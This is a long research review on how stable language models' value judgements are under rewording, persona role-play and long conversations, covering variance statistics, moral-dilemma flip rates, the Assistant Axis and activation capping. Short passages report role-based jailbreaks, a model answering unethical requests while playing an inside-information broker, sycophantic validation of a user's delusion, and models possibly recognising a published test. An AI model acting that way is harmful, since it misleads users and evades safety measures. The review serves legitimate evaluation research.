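An average can hide a large effect on a few questions. If rewording completely reverses the answers to five questions out of 100 and has no effect on the rest, the average flip rate is 5%, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

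### Dividing the variation among its sources

With more than two wordings, testers can apply the correction for chance to variances. Libert and colleagues calculate s², the variance of a model's rates across wordings, and subtract the amount that chance would produce with n runs of each:

variance due to wording = s² − p̄(1 − p̄)/n,

where p̄ is the average rate. Suppose that five wordings produce rates of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, so that s² is 0.025. With 100 runs of each, chance accounts for 0.0021, and the remainder corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 points between wordings. With ten runs of each, chance accounts for 0.021, and the same five rates imply a standard deviation of only 6 points.

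If the true standard deviation is 15 points, wording contributes 0.0225 to the variance of a single answer and repetition contributes about 0.19. Repetition is then responsible for 89% of the variation, which makes wording look unimportant. But averaging reduces the two parts differently. With K wordings and n runs of each, the variance of the overall average is

(variance due to wording)/K + (variance due to repetition)/(K × n).

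Extra repeats reduce only the second term. A tester with 100 runs to spend gets these results:

| Design | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 runs | 16 points |
| 10 wordings, 10 runs each | 6 points |
| 50 wordings, 2 runs each | 5 points |

The first design can give almost the same rate on every repetition, even if that rate is far from the average over wordings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) gives a tutorial on generalizability theory, the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. It states that agreement between runs supports conclusions only about that one prompt and model. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation by Žatuchin in which going from 1 repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

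A tester who tries every combination can also measure how much of the variance comes from language and from the choice of model. Žatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, crossed 20 brands, eight languages, three providers' models and 15 prompts, and used software to score how favourable each of 12,933 replies was. Language accounted for 26.49% of the variance in scores and brand for 1.46%. Without the English replies, language accounted for only 5.07%. The software had been trained to judge sentiment on tweets, and English was the only one of the eight languages in its documented training data for that task, so part of the difference between languages may come from the scoring rather than the replies. A study of values could have the same problem if a program sorts free-text answers into choices.

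A percentage of variance therefore describes a particular set of languages, models and questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends averaging over wordings and repeats, which are samples from many possible ones, but reporting results separately for each temperature and model. This suits the study of values well, because an average of one model that always answers yes and another that always answers no describes neither model.

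### How many repeats a sound estimate needs

For a single question, the number of runs needed to detect an effect of rewording depends on the size of the effect. If rewording lowers how often the model makes a given choice from 80% to 60%, a tester needs about 80 runs of each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 runs of each wording, and a fall to 75% takes about 1,100.

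Testers often run each wording ten times, which is too few to tell whether rewording changes the answer to a single question. With so few runs, squaring the observed difference in rates also overstates the excess disagreement. In the example of 80% and 60%, the true excess is 4 points, and random error in the two rates adds another 4 on average. Ten runs can be enough if the tester subtracts this error and averages over hundreds of questions.

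To check whether a difference could be due to chance, a tester can pool the answers to both wordings, split them at random into two groups, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of random splits that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) applies this test to free text by measuring the similarity between replies, and Rauba and colleagues later developed the same approach. They calculate the size of the shift separately from its p-value, because with enough runs even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant.

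Pilot data can't always show in advance how many repeats are needed. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which examines how many brands models recommend, reports a case with five prompts, each run five times. The best estimate was that comparing the prompts reliably would take 56 runs, but the plausible range started at 19 and had no upper limit, because the prompts might not have differed at all. In another part of the study, with 250 questions and three models, differences between combinations of model and question accounted for 83.8% of the variance, so far fewer repeats would be enough. But each question had only one wording, so the 83.8% includes any effect of wording.

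### An experiment that could separate the views

None of these studies varies wording, task and temperature together on a large set of value questions. Such a test might use 50 questions, 20 wordings, five tasks and two temperatures, with 20 runs of every combination. That comes to 200,000 choices per model, slightly fewer than Trhlik and colleagues collected for each of theirs. The tester would fix the wordings beforehand and have people answer several versions of each question, to check that the wording doesn't change their answers. The tester would also measure shifts in log-odds as well as in percentages, since a change of temperature can make the same shift look large or small.

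If flips are noise around a single ranking, rewording should shift the log-odds only modestly on every question, and should reverse the majority choice only where the model's average preference is slight. If the sceptics are right, some wordings should reverse choices that are nearly unanimous under most other wordings. If the contextual view is right, choices should differ more between tasks than between wordings of the same task, and the differences between tasks should keep their direction when the wording changes. The results could well differ between questions, so the tester should publish them for each question as well as the average.

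## Whether small changes predict the effect of larger ones

A tester can try twenty wordings of a question, but users will make larger changes the tester never thought of. They may tell the story from another side, mention what their friends think, or ask for an explanation before the verdict. Testing small changes is useful mainly if a model that keeps its choice under them also keeps it under larger changes like these.

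A small change to the prompt won't reverse a choice that a model makes almost every time. Suppose a model picks A in 95% of runs, a log-odds of about 3, and rewording the prompt shifts the log-odds by about 0.3 in either direction. The model will still pick A in most runs under every rewording. But this result doesn't show whether changing the narrator would shift the log-odds by 0.3 or by 5. To predict the effect of a new narrator, a tester has to assume that choices that shift little under one kind of change also shift little under others.

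### Verdicts on everyday disputes

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this assumption in a March 2026 study of everyday moral dilemmas. They collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Four models could decide that the narrator was at fault, the other person was, everyone was, no one was, or the post lacked information. Each model judged every original post three times, and its most frequent verdict became the reference answer.

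Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then wrote eleven new versions of each post, which resulted in 129,156 further judgments. Three versions had surface edits, such as a new sentence about the weather. Two changed how the narrator told the story (a change of viewpoint, in the paper's terms). The other six added a persuasive remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing."

Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, persuasive remarks 10.8%, and changes of viewpoint 24.3%. The surface edits probably caused a few of those flips, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva place the 7.5% within the noise floor. They base that floor on the models' failure to give three identical verdicts on 4% to 13% of the original posts, which overstates how often a single new verdict would differ by chance. A model that departs from its usual verdict in 5% of runs will fail to give three identical verdicts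 on 14% of posts, but a single new verdict will differ from the reference only about 6% of the time. Measured the same way as the flips, the average floor would be roughly 3% to 6% instead of the published 8.3%.

Another experiment changed the answer format for 1,200 of the original and altered posts. The models gave their verdict before explaining it, explained first, or received the same instructions in the system prompt, a message developers place before the conversation. Verdicts matched across these formats only 67.6% of the time, although the paper's breakdown by model gives 71% to 78%. This result can't safely be compared directly with the 24.3%, because the sample had equal numbers of four verdicts. Easily flipped verdicts (those that blame everyone or no one) therefore made up a larger share of the sample than of the full set.

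The results for each model show how far one kind of stability predicts another:

| Model | Three runs not identical | Surface edits | Viewpoint | Persuasive remarks | Explanation first | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% |
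| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% |

GPT-4.1 repeated its verdicts most reliably and flipped least under a new viewpoint. But it flipped slightly more often than the others after persuasive remarks, and much more often when its instructions moved to the system prompt. The last two columns come from only 100 unaltered posts per model. The team chose those posts using GPT-4.1's verdicts, which may have exaggerated its figures. Even so, sampling error can't easily explain the 28-point gap between GPT-4.1 and Claude.

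### What changed along with the viewpoint

Only one of the two viewpoint versions changed the narrator. It retold the story in the third person, with the writer as "the main person", and flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other stayed in the first person but removed the forum's vocabulary, so that, for example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" It still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, so most of the effect appeared without a change of narrator.

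The answer labels changed too. The models judged the original posts using the forum's abbreviations, such as NTA for "Not the Asshole", and the third-person rewrites using plain labels such as "At_Fault". Moving the instructions or asking for the explanation first changed more than a fifth of verdicts on unaltered posts, so the new labels could account for a good part of the 24.3%. The forum's vocabulary may also lead the models to judge as its readers do, and those readers tend to side with the narrator. On the contextual view, removing that vocabulary would change the model's setting, much as a new deployment context does. Having the models judge the third-person posts with the original labels would show how much of the effect comes from the change in viewpoint.

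### Ranking cases and certifying them

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested whether variability in a model's verdicts on the original post predicts flips. They sampled 15 verdicts on each of 200 posts and measured variability as entropy, scaled from 0 to 1. The paper's abstract gives correlations with the flip rate of 0.37 to 0.71 across models, but its results section gives 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The lower figures are safer to use because they come from measuring variability on 14 of the runs and counting flips against the remaining one, so a single odd verdict can't raise both measures.

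A correlation of this size is useful for ranking. If both measures followed a bell curve, the chance that the more variable of two posts is also the more easily flipped would be

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

This gives 57% for a correlation of 0.23, 66% for 0.49 and 75% for 0.71, compared with 50% by chance. Someone with time to review only a tenth of a model's verdicts would therefore do better to pick the most variable ones than a random sample.

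Entropy is much less useful for confirming that a particular verdict will hold. For posts with an entropy of 0.05, where the model gave nearly the same verdict every time, the fitted chance of a flip was still 15% to 25%. At 0.4, roughly the entropy of a 65–35 split between two verdicts, the chance was about double, at 35% to 55%.

The abstract also reports that 37.9% of dilemmas had no flips under the surface edits but flipped under a new viewpoint. Since 59.0% of dilemmas had no surface flips, nearly two-thirds of those flipped under a new viewpoint, if both figures count a flip by any of the four models. On that reading, each dilemma had eight chances to flip under a new viewpoint, with four models and two versions. If those chances were independent and each had a 24.3% probability, 89% of dilemmas would flip at least once. The rate among dilemmas with no surface flips was lower, so the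 surface edits may have given some useful warning, even though they missed many cases.

The three models that never traded on the insider tip kept refusing through 27,000 trials with altered prompts. Libert and colleagues point out that the models may have a robust objection to insider trading, or may have learned to recognise and refuse this published scenario. Every variant kept the scenario's basic structure, so more refusals in similar trials would fit both explanations equally well.

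### Large models and larger pushes

Models that are steadier under rewording may be easier to shift with prompts designed to change how they rank values. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) used direct instructions, rubrics, examples in the prompt, scenarios, persuasion and personas to shift how eight models from three families ranked values. Scenarios had the strongest effect. The rankings of large models shifted much more than those of small ones, although larger models had generally been steadier in the questionnaire studies by Moore's and Tosato's teams.

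Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, report a similar pattern. They took dilemmas from the set that Scherrer and colleagues built, each of which offers a way to do some good by breaking a moral rule. Then they made the benefits explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the chooser. Among models known to have fewer than 10 billion weights, 17% of the original dilemmas were near-ties, with a rate between 40% and 60%. Among those above 100 billion, only 6.5% were. Yet making the victim a relative or friend raised the rate of rule-breaking by 3.1 points in the small models and 10.7 points in the large ones. (The large group contained only two models, both versions of DeepSeek-V3.)

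A plausible explanation is that large models understand more of a prompt. A small model may ignore a long argument because it can't follow the reasoning. A large model that reorders its values after a direct instruction may only be following that instruction. Unless we know which prompts gave the model a reason to choose differently, we can't tell whether large models hold their values less firmly or understand prompts better.

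Tang and colleagues also found that some values, such as privacy and respect, are correlated. So a small test of how easily a model's ranking of privacy shifts may help predict something about respect, even if it is little help with unrelated values.

### Values under pressure and under criticism

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, studied which values give way. They wrote 36 scenario templates that set two values against each other, such as power against concern for everyone's welfare, and GPT-4o turned these into 1,440 questions. Ten models answered them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-4o also scored how strongly each reply expressed the relevant value.

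In the pressure condition, the prompt said that delay would cause systemic failure, ruled out compromise and demanded an immediate choice. In the negative framing, it invited the model to criticise a value, and GPT-4o scored the reply from −2 for a critique to +2 for an endorsement. The table covers the seven values with the clearest results under pressure:

| Value | Change in priority under pressure | Attitude when invited to criticise |
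|---|---|---|
| Security | Rose in all 10 models (+0.58) | Close to neutral (+0.03) |
| Achievement | Rose in 9 (+0.39) | Negative in all 10 |
| Conformity | Rose in 8 (+0.33) | Negative in all 10 |
| Self-direction | Fell in 7 | Positive on average (+0.57) |
| Stimulation | Fell in 9 (−0.32) | Negative in all 10 |
| Pleasure | Fell in all 10 (−0.47) | Negative in all 10 |
| Tradition | Fell in 9 (−0.54) | Negative in all 10 |

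Universalism, or concern for all people and for nature, resisted criticism most, averaging +0.79. Benevolence towards people close to the chooser averaged +0.24. The models readily criticised power as a value.

Which value seemed firmer depended on the test. Under pressure, self-direction lost priority and achievement gained it, but the models defended self-direction against criticism and every model agreed to criticise achievement. A tester who had used only one of these tests would have wrongly predicted the result of the other.

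The scores are also hard to interpret as measures of firmness. A threat of systemic failure is a good reason to put safety first, so a sensible chooser with unchanged values might well do the same. Because the priorities are relative, a rise for security has to lower something else, and pleasure may have fallen only for that reason. Power and conformity scored slightly below zero even when the prompt invited praise (−0.06 and −0.11), so the models had little attachment to either value for criticism to reduce.

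A smaller check in the same paper gives better evidence that small changes predict larger ones. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues put Qwen3-Max under three strengths of pressure, and the resulting patterns of change had an average correlation of 0.835. The effects of weak pressure therefore predicted fairly well which values stronger pressure of the same kind would raise or lower. They may not have predicted by how much, because the correlation would be just as high if stronger pressure moved every value twice as far. The check covered only one model.

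A prompt can be too strong to be informative. When a prompt told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone governed by one supreme principle, the assigned value came first in all 20 trials. This included power, which had ranked ninth of the ten values for GPT-5.2 and last for Qwen3-Max. If a prompt can override every value, the test can't distinguish the values the model holds firmly from those it doesn't.

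### Relevant changes and changes that are only bigger

A flip counts against a value when the change gave the model no reason to choose differently. Sauter and Schirmer's changes arguably did give it a reason. Most people who wouldn't smuggle medicine for a stranger can imagine doing it for their own child. When Sauter and Schirmer put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, all three kinds of change increased rule-breaking, by 8.3 to 12.2 points. Nearly all of the 22 models moved in the same direction, mostly by 5 to 15 points. A model whose choices didn't change at all might hold its values firmly, or it might have missed a difference that people noticed.

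The average shift was about the same whether a model had started out strict or lenient. For each kind of change, Sauter and Schirmer fitted a line to the models' average rates of rule-breaking before and after it. The slopes were between 0.87 and 1.07, where a slope of 1 means that the shift doesn't depend on the starting point. Because these rates are averages over many dilemmas, near-ties could still flip more easily than other choices, and models with more near-ties did flip more often. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had few near-ties and still reversed many of their choices.

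In the Reddit study, changes more relevant to blame didn't always flip more verdicts. Adding the narrator's admission that they had reacted this way before flipped 12.1% of verdicts, while removing the forum's vocabulary, which is irrelevant to blame, flipped 21.3%, though the answer labels also changed. Some remarks had the opposite of their intended effect. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. When he ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he had, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him.

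In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) used cues with little or no moral content to push models' choices in both directions. In one of their three tests, a model had to choose which of two groups to save, such as left-handed or right-handed people, after the user stated a preference or cited a survey. Across the tests, short cues moved choice rates by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, while rerunning the original prompts moved them by 1.1 to 2.5. In an extreme case from a test of stereotypes about age, DeepSeek's rate went from 47% to either 2% or 95%, depending on which answer the prompt attributed to a helpful and thoughtful assistant.

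The original answers only weakly predicted whether a push one way would have more effect than the opposite push. In two of the tests, about 40% of the cases with no detectable leaning still showed this unevenness. The strength of the original leaning explained at most 17% of the variation in it. An even split on repeated runs therefore doesn't show that a model is equally easy to move in both directions.

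Comparing how a model responds to good and bad advice can help show whether it is responding to reasons or only to pressure. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) applied the same social nudge to factual and moral questions, sometimes in a helpful direction and sometimes in a harmful one. More capable models were more selective about which nudges they followed on factual questions, but on moral questions models complied almost regardless of direction. We would expect a model that held a moral value firmly to resist nudges against that value more than nudges towards it.

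### Ranking first and pushing afterwards

To test whether small changes predict the effect of larger ones, a tester should rank questions by their sensitivity to small changes, then apply larger changes that were not used in the ranking. Existing data would allow a partial test. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva recorded each model's verdict on every post under three surface edits and two changes of viewpoint. For each model separately, anyone with those records could group the posts by how many surface edits flipped the verdict, from none to three, and compare how often a change of viewpoint flipped it in each group.

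A fuller experiment might start with 1,000 value questions. The tester would measure the average and variation of each choice's log-odds across 20 rewordings, then publish the resulting ranking. Only after that would another team choose the larger changes, such as a new narrator, a different task, a deadline or a remark about what friends think, while keeping the answer labels the same. Each change would have two versions of similar length, one that a panel of people judged relevant to the choice and one they judged irrelevant.

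The main test uses the irrelevant versions. If small changes predict the effect of larger ones, flips should become steadily more common from the least sensitive tenth of questions to the most sensitive. The ranking should also predict flips better than one based only on repeated runs of the original prompt. Otherwise, the rewordings add nothing. A low flip rate on the relevant versions would be harder to interpret, since some of those choices ought to change.

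A good correlation would not be enough to certify the least sensitive tenth. If the model's choice flips on none of n questions, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is about 3% with 100 questions and 1% with 300. It would apply only to questions and changes like those in the experiment, so the second team would need to draw its changes from what users actually do.

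## Persona drift in role-play and long conversations

A model playing Gandalf, the kindly wizard in Tolkien's novels, should answer questions about power differently from the same model playing Sauron, the tyrant. If the answers matched, the model would be playing at least one of them badly. Role-play complicates any test that treats a changed answer as a sign that the model holds a value weakly. The tester has to separate changes the role calls for from changes with an irrelevant cause, such as an earlier chat about grammar.

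One solution is to vary the role and the irrelevant detail separately. A model should behave differently as Gandalf than as Sauron, and the difference should be the same whether the preceding chat was about chess or poetry. Persona drift is more worrying when a model leaves its usual character without anyone asking it to than when it drops an assigned role and returns to its usual character.

### Tolkien's characters after unrelated chats

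In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested 21 models that are now long outdated. Each model played 60 characters from Tolkien or 50 real people, including Gandhi and Stalin. A second copy of the model played a human user and opened a conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, the Battle of Hastings or chess. After three messages, the researchers gave the character one item from a standard 40-item questionnaire about ten values, such as benevolence, power and tradition. They asked each item separately after the same conversation, so no answer could influence another.

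The team measured stability in two ways. For rank-order stability, they ranked the characters on one value after each topic and correlated the rankings. The correlation is high if Gandalf is more benevolent than Sauron whatever the topic. For profile stability (psychologists call it ipsative), they ranked the ten values within one character and correlated those rankings across topics. This correlation is high if Gandalf always puts benevolence above power.

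Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct had the highest rank-order stability, at 0.43 when playing Tolkien's characters and 0.50 when playing real people. Psychologists who followed people over time found correlations of 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12, and 0.66 between 20 and 28. The rankings of Mixtral's characters therefore changed more between topics than people's rankings did over those years. Some of that change may be chance, because each conversation was a random sample. Kovač and colleagues don't report how stable the rankings are across two conversations on the same topic.

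When they lengthened the conversations from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's rank-order stability fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, while its profile stability hardly changed. A simple model shows how both can happen. Suppose that a character's score on a value is the sum of the language model's general leaning on that value, the character's own deviation from it, and a random disturbance from the conversation. If these have standard deviations m, c and e, then approximately

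rank-order stability = c² / (c² + e²),

profile stability = (m² + c²) / (m² + c² + e²).

With m = 1 and c = e = 0.5, rank-order stability is 0.50 and profile stability is 0.83. If the characters become more alike and c falls to 0.2, rank-order stability falls to 0.14, but profile stability only falls to 0.81.

Kovač and colleagues confirmed that the characters became more alike. As the conversations grew longer, the characters' profiles moved towards the one Mixtral gave with no role and no conversation. Mixtral was drifting out of its roles and back to its own tendencies, so its low score is evidence that it role-plays poorly rather than that it holds its values weakly. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes a similar decline over 100 turns. An instruction in the first turn to express strong benevolence, or strong opposition to it, gradually lost its effect, and the answers drifted towards neutral.

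*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports much less movement in a simulated society. On its stricter measure, 1.9% of GPT-4o's personas and 6.4% of the small model Gemma-4-E4B's changed their value position. But the paper compared each persona's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, so it probably understates drift. This comparison also can't detect a persona that started with the wrong value position, and the models struggled to keep moderate personas moderate.

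Questionnaires may miss changes in behavior too. In *Stable Personas* (2026), seven models played people with different levels of ADHD. Their self-descriptions stayed consistent, but observers saw fewer signs of ADHD as the conversation went on. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) found the same pattern, but cautions that the later turns may have offered fewer chances to show the trait. Kovač and colleagues compared answers with behavior by having models play Tolkien characters who could give coins to a beggar. Even in the most stable models, the correlation between a character's benevolence score and its generosity was below 0.3.

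### Variation within a persona and across personas

A later benchmark puts the two kinds of variation into separate formulas. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models 100 personas and a moral questionnaire with 30 questions, each on a scale from 0 to 5. They asked every question ten times for every persona, at a temperature of 0.1. Let μ_pq be the mean rating for persona p on question q, and σ_pq the standard deviation over the repeats. Moral robustness is

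R = 1 / (average of σ_pq over all personas and questions).

Moral susceptibility measures how far the personas' mean ratings differ from each other:

τ_q = √( average over p of (μ_pq − μ̄_q)² ),

S = average of τ_q over all questions,

where μ̄_q is the mean rating for question q across personas. If half the personas average 5 on a question and the other half average 3, τ for that question is 1. The table gives a selection of the results:

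| Model | Robustness R | Susceptibility S |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.70 |

Across models, robustness varied by a factor of 33 and susceptibility by a factor of only 1.6. Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in log robustness. Robustness and susceptibility were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so a model can shift a great deal between personas and still play each one steadily.

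R measures only sampling stability, which is narrower than the word "robustness" suggests. The prompt for each persona and question never changed, so R doesn't show how rewording it would affect the answers. Because R is a reciprocal, it also magnifies differences among steady models. If one answer in a set of ten is off by a single point, the standard deviation is 0.32. DeepSeek V3's score is what we would see if nearly every set had one such answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's is what we would see if about 3 sets in 100 did.

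Susceptibility is neither good nor bad in itself. A model that ignored every role would score zero, and a model that swapped the morals of a pirate and a nun would score the same as one that played both correctly. Testing whether a model's answers change in the right way requires an independent standard for how each persona should answer.

Costa and colleagues suggest that robustness comes mainly from the later training that shapes a model's character, and susceptibility from the earlier training on general text. The data don't establish this, because companies differ in both stages. Family also accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility. This wasn't statistically significant, but with only 15 models, the lack of significance is weak evidence that family doesn't matter.

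Average scores can also hide changes in how a persona's answers fit together. In *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, Yuan (2026) had GPT-4o fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire as American and Chinese-American personas, with the questions in different orders. Randomising the order reduced Yuan's measure by 21% for the average traits. Mismatched orders reduced it by 42% for the correlations among a persona's answers, but with a shared order it recovered to 84%, above the 76% for the averages. The correlations therefore depended heavily on question order, and the average traits less so.

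### How to find the Assistant Axis

Most people talk to a chatbot's usual character, the helpful assistant, and never ask it to play another. For them, the question is whether the assistant character lasts. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. At each layer, a model's activations form a list of thousands of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

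The team wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and put 240 questions to the model under each prompt. That gave 1,200 replies per role. Another model discarded the replies that didn't play the part, and the team averaged the activations over the rest to get one point for each role. They did the same for replies in which the model behaved normally. The Assistant Axis is the direction

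v = (average for the normal assistant) − (average over the fully played roles).

To check whether this direction meant anything, the researchers looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without labelling which one was the assistant. In all three models, the result was close to v. Evaluators and consultants were at the assistant end, and bards and ghosts were at the other. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end also changed the models' behaviour. When Qwen was asked where it came from while playing an economist, it normally named the company that built it, but after the push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

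### Which conversations cause drift

To track a conversation, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over each reply and measured how far along v that average lay. Three other models took turns playing the user in 100 conversations on each subject, each up to 15 turns long. All three tested models stayed close to the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

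The model's position was lowest after messages that pressed it to reflect on its own workings, demanded an account of its inner experience, asked for a distinctive authorial voice or disclosed emotional distress. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept it near the assistant end and could also bring it back there. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical requests. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its position returned to normal, and in half of the runs it refused the next harmful request, which was for help getting a fake passport.

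The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The second figure can be low even when messages strongly affect the model's position, because movement also depends on the previous message and successive messages tend to be alike. For example, if a message accounts for 65% of the variation in position and the effects of neighbouring messages have a correlation of 0.5, the latest message will explain only about 12% of the variation in movement.

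These results suggest that the model mostly responds to the current state of the conversation rather than steadily losing its character, which fits the contextual view. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* also fits this view. It found that Gemma 2 27B took on the personality of its simulated users, for example by becoming more ironic with ironic users. With neutral users, the topic explained 53% to 64% of the variation in the traits the researchers read from its activations.

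A model can move away from its usual assistant character without acquiring bad values. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen roles that put it into 2,750 starting positions, then asked 440 harmful questions from each. Qwen gave harmful answers more often the further it was from the assistant character, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance explains roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

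### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep models near the assistant end by force, a method they call activation capping. While the model is running, software changes its activations h at certain layers according to the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here v has length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The team set τ near the assistant's typical position and applied the rule at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

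The team tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that use a role to get round a model's refusals. Without capping, between 65% and 89% of such prompts succeeded. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%, so many would still succeed. It caused no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The team chose the layers and τ using results from these same evaluations, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

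As a further check, the researchers replayed several conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a user came to believe they were uncovering a theory of AI consciousness, and Qwen assured them, "You're touching the edges of something real". With capping, Qwen hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. The user's messages stayed the same in the replay, so we don't know how the person would have responded to the more careful replies.

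None of this measures values directly. Capping reduced harmful replies, but Lu and colleagues didn't test whether the capped models' choices on value questions became steadier. The axis is also an imperfect measure of character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction and treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the single correct direction for the assistant.

### Long coding sessions

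In the conversations that Lu and colleagues simulated, models stayed in character while coding. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found that models' manner changed in real coding sessions, which can run to thousands of steps. They copied a session at 12 points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so that no question could affect a later one. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length.

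A model that says it has no preferences in a fresh chat might answer "Python" in the middle of a session. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 3, with 3 for the usual assistant's cautious manner. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler. Among models released by September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

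The drift set in early and then stopped growing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 after one step, while Sonnet 4.6 reached that figure between steps 5 and 25. In a larger set of 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Material from an unrelated session had about the same effect, so the drift seems to come from the kind of text in the prompt rather than the particular history. The absolute size of the effect is less certain, because five judge models gave conflicting results even on its average direction. Their results largely matched on which models drifted more.

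Calling this a change of values would be a stretch. Ding and colleagues claim only a change of manner, and a model that names Python may have leaned towards it all along. A short reminder restored the usual manner almost completely, but it told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences, which is the answer the judge rewards.

Ding and colleagues also moved Qwen 3 32B's activations back towards the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, but its replies became slightly less like the assistant's. A normal position on the axis therefore doesn't guarantee normal behaviour. This doesn't refute the results on capping, because Ding and colleagues changed only one layer, and Lu and colleagues had found that capping works only across several.

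*Drift No More?* (2025) also found that drift levels off, measuring drift from the goals a user states at the start. Reminders of the goal lowered the level at which it settled. Drift levels off whenever something pulls the model back in proportion to how far it has strayed. For example, if each turn removes a fifth of the existing drift and then adds 0.1, the total settles at 0.5 however long the conversation lasts.

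### From one turn to many

Nearly all the tests of values in earlier sections consist of one question and one answer. No published study appears to have tested whether a model that is stable in such tests also keeps its values over many turns, so we have to rely on indirect evidence.

In the closest comparison, which concerns safety, *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) scored models on both isolated requests and continuing conversations. The two sets of scores correlated fairly strongly (0.73), but DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth and GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first. Because the scores measure good conduct, they don't show how stable a model is. A very stable model could behave equally badly in both settings, and an unstable one could behave equally well in both.

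Separate studies of the same models give mixed evidence on whether models that answer consistently across repeated runs also drift less in long conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 repeated their moral ratings far more reliably than any other model that Costa and colleagues tested. Yet they drifted by 0.83 and 0.63 points in the long coding session, and Haiku's drift was the largest among the 22 models that Ding and colleagues tested at all 12 points in the session. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 had the most variable attitude to gambles across repeated runs of the four models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested, and it also drifted most among the September models. Because moral ratings, attitudes to gambles and conversational manner are different measures, these cases can show only that consistent answers across repeated runs don't guarantee a steady manner later in a conversation.

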